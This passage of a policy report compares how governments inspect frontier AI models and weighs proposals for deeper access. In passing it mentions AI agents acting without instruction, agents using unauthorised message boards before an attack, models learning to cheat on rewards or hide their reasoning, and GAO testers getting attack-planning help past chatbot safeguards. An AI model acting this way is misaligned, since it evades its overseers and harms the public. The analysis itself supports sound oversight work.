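The group will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents to the government under existing law. At its first meeting, in October, it set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

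The group's announced milestones so far concern AI companies' own controls and give government scientists no new access. On 3 December, members of the group met companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

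CAISSI still publishes advice. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* names CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center as partners. One practice is to assess the risks before a training run. An inspector would want to read that assessment, but the guidance doesn't require the developer to show it to her.

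### Tests that need no permission

Governments can also examine a product as any customer would. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about an explosive device and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance on all four, such as refused requests or suspended accounts, but got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

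Covert testing prevents the developer from preparing a special version or adjusting its filters for the inspector. But the GAO had access only to the public products, so its results mainly concern their safeguards. Its investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, and there was no comparison group working without AI, so the test can't show how much the platforms added. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the platforms. It released its report in November but withheld the prompts and did not say in the detailed findings which platform gave which answers.

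Scientists can also study a model without permission if its developer has published the weights. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. Published weights allow every white-box method, and the developer can't withdraw them. But they come without the training records, so a government may be able to find out exactly what such a model does without learning why it does it.

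### The European Union

The European Commission, through its AI Office, can inspect any general-purpose model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

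Providers must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. Under Annex XI of the Act, this includes the model's architecture and number of weights, the training methods, the main design choices and what the training optimised for. Providers must also record where the data came from, how they filtered it and how much computing they used. For models with systemic risk, they must add the results of their own evaluations. A scientist could get much of her outside-the-box access from this documentation alone.

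If the file isn't enough, Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow the following steps:

1. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. The Commission can request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It has to state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.
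3. After consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It needs one of two grounds: the information it received was insufficient to judge compliance, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
4. For the evaluation, the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
5. If the evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

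The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, including members of a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Outside scientists can't open an evaluation themselves, but the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to one. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights, checkpoints or helpful-only versions. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover them, but a provider could contest a particular demand, and the Court of Justice might have to decide. An evaluation must also serve to judge whether the provider has met a duty or to investigate a systemic risk, so a scientist who wanted checkpoints to study how a model had learned to plan would have to show that she needed them for one of those purposes. That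 should be fairly easy if she were studying a skill such as hacking.

It is unclear how far the AI Office could examine a model before its release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold for systemic risk, so the Office may hear of a model while it is still in training. But the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Office's power would be most doubtful for a model that its developer never meant to release, such as the OpenAI prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. The Office would also have been unable to examine Mythos 5.1 for as long as Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

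The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. This gives providers a strong incentive to hand over what the Commission requests, but it can't make their engineers point out which files are most relevant.

Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives some of this information without a formal request. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to sending the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the company's assessment of its risks and any outside evaluations. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter. A company that does not sign must show in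 some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has the same powers over it.

The duties on providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but does not require it to publish the results of its evaluations. The AI Office can also hold a dialogue or request documents without announcing it, so public announcements don't reliably show how much it has examined.

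### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover models for internal use. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the filing system through its provincial offices.

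Companies generally complete the filing before they open a service to the public, so it works much like a licence, though the measures don't describe it as one. The provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do so, then submits the assessment with supporting material, such as its data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can test the service before they accept the filing.

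A technical document from February 2024, which became a national standard the following year, set out what the assessment should contain. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Staff put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything.

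A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to estimate the share of acceptable answers quite well. If 900 are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. But the result describes the model together with its filters, on questions the provider has chosen. It shows whether the service produces forbidden content, and shows almost nothing about whether the model could break into a network.

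Article 19 of the measures is more useful for understanding how a model was made. During an inspection, the provider has to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and to give officials the technical help and data they need. Officials have to keep business secrets confidential. As written, this power resembles the European power to request information. A provider that won't correct a breach can have its service suspended. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, and 302 were on the register at the end of 2024. The lists show which services have passed, but not what the tests found or what officials learned about the training.

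### The systems side by side

| | Who inspects | What they may see | When | Can the developer refuse? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Government scientists | Unreleased models, sometimes with filters off and raw reasoning visible; guaranteed access unknown | Before and after release; minimum time unknown | Yes | Selected results, some in detail; no full list of tests |
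| US: CAISSI | Government scientists, with experts from other agencies | Models with reduced or no safeguards; exact terms unknown | Before and after release; minimum time unknown | Yes | Number of evaluations; test reports have stopped |
| US: order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | "Access" to models with advanced hacking abilities; form unknown | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes, legally | The order, but not the framework (as of 10 September 2026) or the results |
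| EU: AI Office | Commission staff and appointed experts | Documents, and the model through APIs or other means, including source code | Mainly once the model is on the market | No, on pain of a fine | List of models with systemic risk; no duty to publish evaluations |
| China: CAC | National and provincial officials | The service, the provider's assessment, and explanations of data and algorithms | Usually before public launch, and in later inspections | No, if it serves the public in mainland China | Lists of filed services, without test results |

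## Proposals for deeper government access and the objections to them

Most proposals for deeper access concern the United States, where most leading developers are based and can refuse access to government scientists. Some would help officials learn how developers build their models, while others would let officials decide whether a model may go on sale.

### Who would get to see what

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. Outsiders can't easily observe this research because developers use the relevant systems internally first. The group, which includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, asks policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports could cover how much of the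 research AI systems do, how fast efficiency improves, how people oversee the systems, and what has gone wrong. Governments could also require accredited private auditors or a government body to evaluate a model before its developer deploys it internally, or to work inside certain companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would file a confidential quarterly report on how far it has automated its research, and another report within four business days of a material change. The reports would rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work's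 output that a person reviewed. Government examiners would also test the models and inspect safety practices. In October, while Jay Clayton's task force was working on its recommendations, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework for this kind of disclosure.

ARI's plan doesn't require official permission for each release, but officials could halt development or use in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

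Third Way, a Washington think tank, wants developers to need permission to release a model. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory safety vetting, with a ban on releasing any model that fails. Decisions would have a time limit, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models before the public did. The vetting could be done by CAISI or by government-licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Vetting before release would do little about models that developers keep for their own use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses.

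The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the NSA's voluntary programme but adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work for government agencies under long-term contracts. The agencies would still make the final decision.

Several bills in Congress focus more on documents than on access to models. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a sponsor, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set rules on what developers must tell the agency and the public, including how they train a model. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* adds that the required information would include training data and computing power. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies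 to disclose more* that senators have a separate measure that would create disclosure duties enforced by the FTC. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, relies on IVOs to verify companies' safety claims.

| Proposal | Who gets access | To what | When | By what power | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Governments; private auditors | Data on automated research; models and research practices | Regularly, and before internal use | Suggested legal duties | Understanding, with possible limits on development later |
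| ARI | Government examiners, later with private help | Quarterly filings, models, safety practices | Throughout development and use | Statute | Understanding of automated research; compliance with standards |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed private auditors | The model and its safeguards | Before release, with continuing checks | Statute | Permission to release |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | The NSA's evaluations of hacking ability | Before release to trusted partners | Changes to the existing voluntary programme | Correct classification |
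| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | FTC and the public | Documents on data, training and testing | Before sale, then over the system's lifetime | FTC rules | Information for users |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Safety claims and procedures | During development and use | Statute | Compliance, with emergency orders |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but AISI still tests models by voluntary agreement. The EU's AI Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission could use one to specify access to checkpoints or helpful-only models without amending the Act, as long as it stayed within its powers under Article 92.

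OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 that an international authority inspect the most capable systems. Chan and colleagues also want governments to fund research on verifying international agreements and to share information about incidents with one another. Inspectors verifying an agreement would mainly look for breaches, such as an undeclared training run, so they might learn little about why a model behaves as it does.

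### The argument for inspection

The case for sending government scientists into AI companies can be set out in five premises:

1. Developers hold knowledge about their models that outputs don't reveal.
2. Governments need that knowledge to make good public decisions.
3. Developers won't disclose enough of it unless someone makes them.
4. Government scientists could obtain it and interpret it.
5. The gain from doing so would exceed the cost in money, delay and risk.

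If all five are true, government inspection is better than no inspection, but not necessarily better than using private assessors, academics or public models.

### What developers know

In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball argues that nobody yet knows what good AI safety looks like and that people will find out only through large-scale use. If he is right, developers don't know either, and an inspector will not find a finished explanation in their files.

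An inspector can still find evidence that nobody has analysed. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the training logs recorded this. Developers also hold the data on large-scale use that Ball considers essential.

Some of this knowledge isn't about a model's behaviour at all. Chan and colleagues discuss a number, r, that measures the returns to research effort. Suppose AI software doubles in efficiency r times whenever total research effort doubles. Suppose also that AI systems eventually do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Better software then does more research, and in the simplest model each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by

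2<sup>1 − 1/r</sup>

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research and obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The pace would be ten times faster after about 7 doublings of efficiency if r is 1.9, or after about 20 if r is 1.2. To narrow the range, a government would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research, which it can't learn by querying a model.

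### Whether officials need it

Governments regulate many products by their results. They can make a company pay for harm without knowing how it made the product, and leave the company to work out how to avoid causing harm. This may be enough for ordinary faults in a chatbot, but it works poorly for harm too large for any company to pay for, or for dangers that start inside a laboratory before there is a product.

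Officials are also making large decisions already. On 12 June 2026, according to Sexton, the American government issued an export-control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order. However, the comparison he cites is about coding, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally dangerous.

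A scientist could have tested whether the jailbreak let people do something harmful that they couldn't already do with other models, which was the question that mattered here. With helpful-only versions of Fable 5 and its rivals, she might have had a useful answer within days. But earlier evaluations had taken place without the officials who made the decision, so the case is also a warning that deeper access achieves little if the results don't reach the people who decide.

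### Whether developers would tell them anyway

Developers already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic has published its own estimate of the share of its research that AI systems carry out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the six companies that signed the accord agreed to outside evaluations. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) welcomed proposals for measuring automated research from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He compared them to pedals and sensors for a car, which would make it easier to change course or slow down in a crisis.

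Chan and colleagues find that what companies report is incomplete and uneven, and that mandatory reporting schemes either don't cover internal research adequately or don't specify what to measure. If companies choose their own measures, they can pick ones that suit them, and nobody can compare companies that use different measures. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish a system card, a document describing a model and its tests, when they deploy a model. This would help customers, but it would come too late for a model the company was already using internally.

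These gaps are an argument for compulsory reports, which are cheaper than inspections. ARI would also never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which should make companies more candid. But a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's training process exposed some of its models' reasoning to the reward function for a long time before the company found out, and quarterly reports would have been wrong until then. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check at least some reports against the code and the logs.

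### Whether government scientists could interpret it

The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Ball argues that outside examiners will need the same expertise, and that government agencies can't offer the pay, computing power and flexibility to attract people who have it. As an example, he says CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. Sexton also considers CAISI's budget too small, putting it at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million.

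A draft of the Great American AI Act, a bill on frontier AI and related policy, would have raised the budget to $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The increase would matter for studies of what causes a model's behaviour. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of free computing in their six-day investigation at OpenAI, which is almost 3% of a $15 million budget but 0.4% of a $100 million one.

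The staff shortage is a good argument against giving the government every task at once. ARI lists five areas of risk that each developer must address. Covering six companies would require 30 examinations per cycle, or 60 if two teams studied each risk at each company. ARI expects the number of examinations to be a greater problem than the examiners' competence. It suggests housing the examiners in a national laboratory, which can have special powers over hiring and pay.

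Private examiners are scarce too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, notes that neither the methods for the plan's severe-risk evaluations nor a certified group of assessors exists yet. At present, a government team could realistically study two or three questions in depth, since AISI already does this kind of work, but not certify every model against every risk.

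### When inspection becomes a licence

Developers probably fear delay most. Ball argues that the June 2026 executive order created a licensing system that was voluntary in name only. By his account, the government first withdrew public access to Fable 5, and then OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. He says nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials without a standard would say no every time.

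A developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a 30-day review takes up about a fifth of it. Ball adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide.

His prediction was too strong, since the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. But ARI, which favours regulation, agreed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. Sexton says the government already has a standing veto in practice. People who favour different remedies therefore agree that review has become a form of licensing.

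A law on scientific inspection could let a model's release go ahead on a set date even if the scientists haven't finished, and give the power to block the release to a different agency, subject to court review. Developers would still worry about what the scientists might pass on, but they would know who could act on that information and what evidence would be required.

Ball's own proposal also includes a form of licensing. He suggests that governments could require the largest companies to hold certificates from private auditors to take part in the AI field. His objection is strongest against secret rules and unlimited discretion, and much weaker against scientists who study a model without deciding what happens to it.

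### One agency in several roles

Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. Mistakes are a real risk even with good testers. For example, a misconfigured router spoiled part of AISI's Zero Energy test, and outsiders know to discount those results only because the fault became public.

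The federally funded research centres could check the NSA's methods because they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A centre could probably report a technical fault easily, but it might find it harder to say that the whole test measures the wrong thing.

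ARI would also allow one authority to both set the standards and judge whether each developer's safety plan meets them, though its blueprint leaves open the option of dividing this work among several federal bodies. Either way, the regulator would draw on outside research and publish the developers' plans so other experts could look for mistakes. Even an agency that inspects only for understanding, and so has no standard to enforce, needs someone who can repeat its work.

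The NSA has a second reason to want access. Its job includes breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that is good at hacking would help. An official who learns how to make the model find unknown software flaws could tell the developer or keep the method for the agency's own use. The American government already faces this choice with ordinary software flaws. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread with a tool that hackers had reportedly stolen from the NSA. The agency had known about the underlying flaw for years before Microsoft fixed it.

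Clayton is both director of national intelligence and head of the AI task force, which makes the overlap more visible. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he wants the public to see the government as a cop on the beat. Chan and colleagues warn of a wider abuse, in which a government uses badly designed controls to slow research at every company except one it favours.

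The best argument for involving intelligence agencies is that they know things about weapons and foreign attackers that civilian scientists don't. Ball accepts that national-security agencies should test models for the threats they understand best, but thinks they are ill-suited to act as regulators. A civilian agency could hold the access and run an intelligence agency's classified questions in a secure enclave, without giving that agency the model. A sensible additional rule would require inspectors to tell the developer about any flaw they find, with narrow exceptions that a judge or another agency reviews.

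### Theft and secrecy

A second copy of the weights gives thieves a second target. If keeping a copy in a government facility raised the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, and the theft of a frontier model caused $50 billion in damage, the expected cost would be $500 million a year, five times the larger budget proposed for CAISI. Nobody knows the real figures, but if they are close to these, even a small added risk could outweigh a great deal of scientific knowledge.

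This is a strong objection to storing weights in government buildings but a weak one to inspection in general, because scientists can do most of the work on the developer's machines. The fair comparison is between the added risk of a government copy and what scientists could learn only from that copy, which is little for most questions.

Much of the harm from a stolen model might come soon even without the theft. A May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that openly available models trailed the best closed ones by four months. A thief would therefore gain a few months' lead over people who wait for a free model of similar ability. That could be enough time to do serious damage, and the lag may be longer for particular skills, such as designing pathogens. A stolen copy would also help a rival company or country more than it would help a criminal, because the rival would have the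 computers and engineers to develop it further.

Secrecy also reduces what inspection adds to science, because other scientists can't repeat a result or find mistakes in it if they can't read how the team obtained it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

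A simple example shows how much repeating an experiment can help. Suppose a fifth of the explanations that scientists test are true, and their experiment confirms 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, it would confirm 160 true ones and 40 false ones, so a confirmed explanation would have an 80% chance of being right. If a second team ran the same experiment on these 200 and made its errors independently, it would confirm 128 true ones and two false ones, raising the chance to more than 98% for explanations that passed both tests.

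The second team doesn't have to be public. AISI could repeat an American experiment under the same secrecy rules, as long as it built its own test, since two teams that share a faulty simulation will make the same mistake. Governments could then rely much more on secret findings. The wider field would still learn nothing from them, so an agency that wants to contribute to science should publish its methods, try them on public models, and keep secret only the questions and details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Some secrets could also expire, since a training method that is valuable now may be common knowledge in a year.

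### Private assessors

Accredited companies could do some of the inspecting instead. Ball expects them to pay better than agencies, invent new kinds of audit faster, and win more trust abroad because they wouldn't be tied to American foreign policy. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. METR's work at Anthropic supports one part of his argument by showing that a private group can get deep access and attract people able to use it.

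The main difficulty is that, under current proposals, developers would pay the auditors that examine them. Sexton warns that a badly designed scheme could lead auditors to approve models without real scrutiny. ARI proposes routing the fees through a fund that the regulator runs, limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer, and rotating the auditors. Its plan would start with government examiners only. Once the regulator certified that enough private capacity existed, an auditor chosen by the developer would work alongside them. Later, a second auditor, chosen by the government, could take over most of the government's share of the work. Officials would always do some examinations themselves, partly to check the private ones.

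The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private experts instead of relying only on its own. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight could face the same political pressure as those agencies. Its income would also be uncertain because industry fees would be optional.

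Industry could also regulate itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let leading companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. That would put engineers with current knowledge in charge, but it would do the least to address the concern that developers won't disclose enough.

Private assessors can obtain a company's knowledge if a law requires the company to open its records, so they do well on the first four premises. They are less suited to research for its own sake. A developer or regulator that needs a certificate will pay to learn whether the company followed its safety plan, but it has little reason to pay for three more months of work on why a model learned to cheat, especially if the answer would help every other company. Governments fund other basic research for the same reason. Private auditors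 also find it harder to get classified information. Their gravest findings would go to the government anyway, because the FRONTIER Act would give an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

### Academics with protected access

University researchers have the strongest incentive to publish and to find fault with one another's work. They could get access the way economists in the United States get confidential census records. Those economists swear to keep the data secret, work in secure rooms, and have officials check their results before taking them away. A similar centre for AI could let approved researchers study old checkpoints, which would put trade secrets at less risk than studying the newest ones. For tests on public products, developers could promise not to sue or ban researchers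 who act in good faith.

Academics cannot compel a company to give them access, so they would need a government to obtain it for them. Few have security clearances or enough computing power to study a frontier model, and a doctoral student may soon want a job at the company she is studying or at a rival. Publication can take months, which is too slow for advice on a release next week but matters little for a study of how a skill develops. The EU's rules already let the Commission appoint independent experts, so a professor could spend a year as a government inspector and then publish whatever the confidentiality rules allow.

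### Open-weight models as a substitute

Scientists can avoid most of these problems by studying open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments without permission, theft is not a concern because the weights are already public, and no developer has to delay a release. If studying open-weight models provided the same knowledge, the case for inspecting closed models would be much weaker.

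A lag of four months doesn't matter for many questions. For instance, scientists can use models that are a few months old to study whether a probe can reliably detect that a model recognises a test. But an official who has to respond to a new ability can't wait for an open model to acquire it. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If the four-month lag applied to hacking too, the best closed model could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open one could.

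Published weights also come without the training records, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that companies disclose very little about the science and common practices of AI development, for both open-weight and closed models. A few research groups do publish everything. The Pythia models, for example, come with their training data and 154 checkpoints each, but the largest has only 12 billion weights. Researchers can use them to learn how to trace a behaviour to its origin, but the models are too weak to show most of the behaviours that worry governments.

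Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones, because the developers may have used different data, rewards or designs. Government scientists could use their limited access to check. If they found on several open models that a particular kind of reward teaches a model to hide its reasoning, they could ask a developer for the few checkpoints and reward records needed to test whether the same thing happened in a frontier model. This would take far less access than searching the whole training record for a cause, and other scientists could repeat everything except the test on the frontier model.
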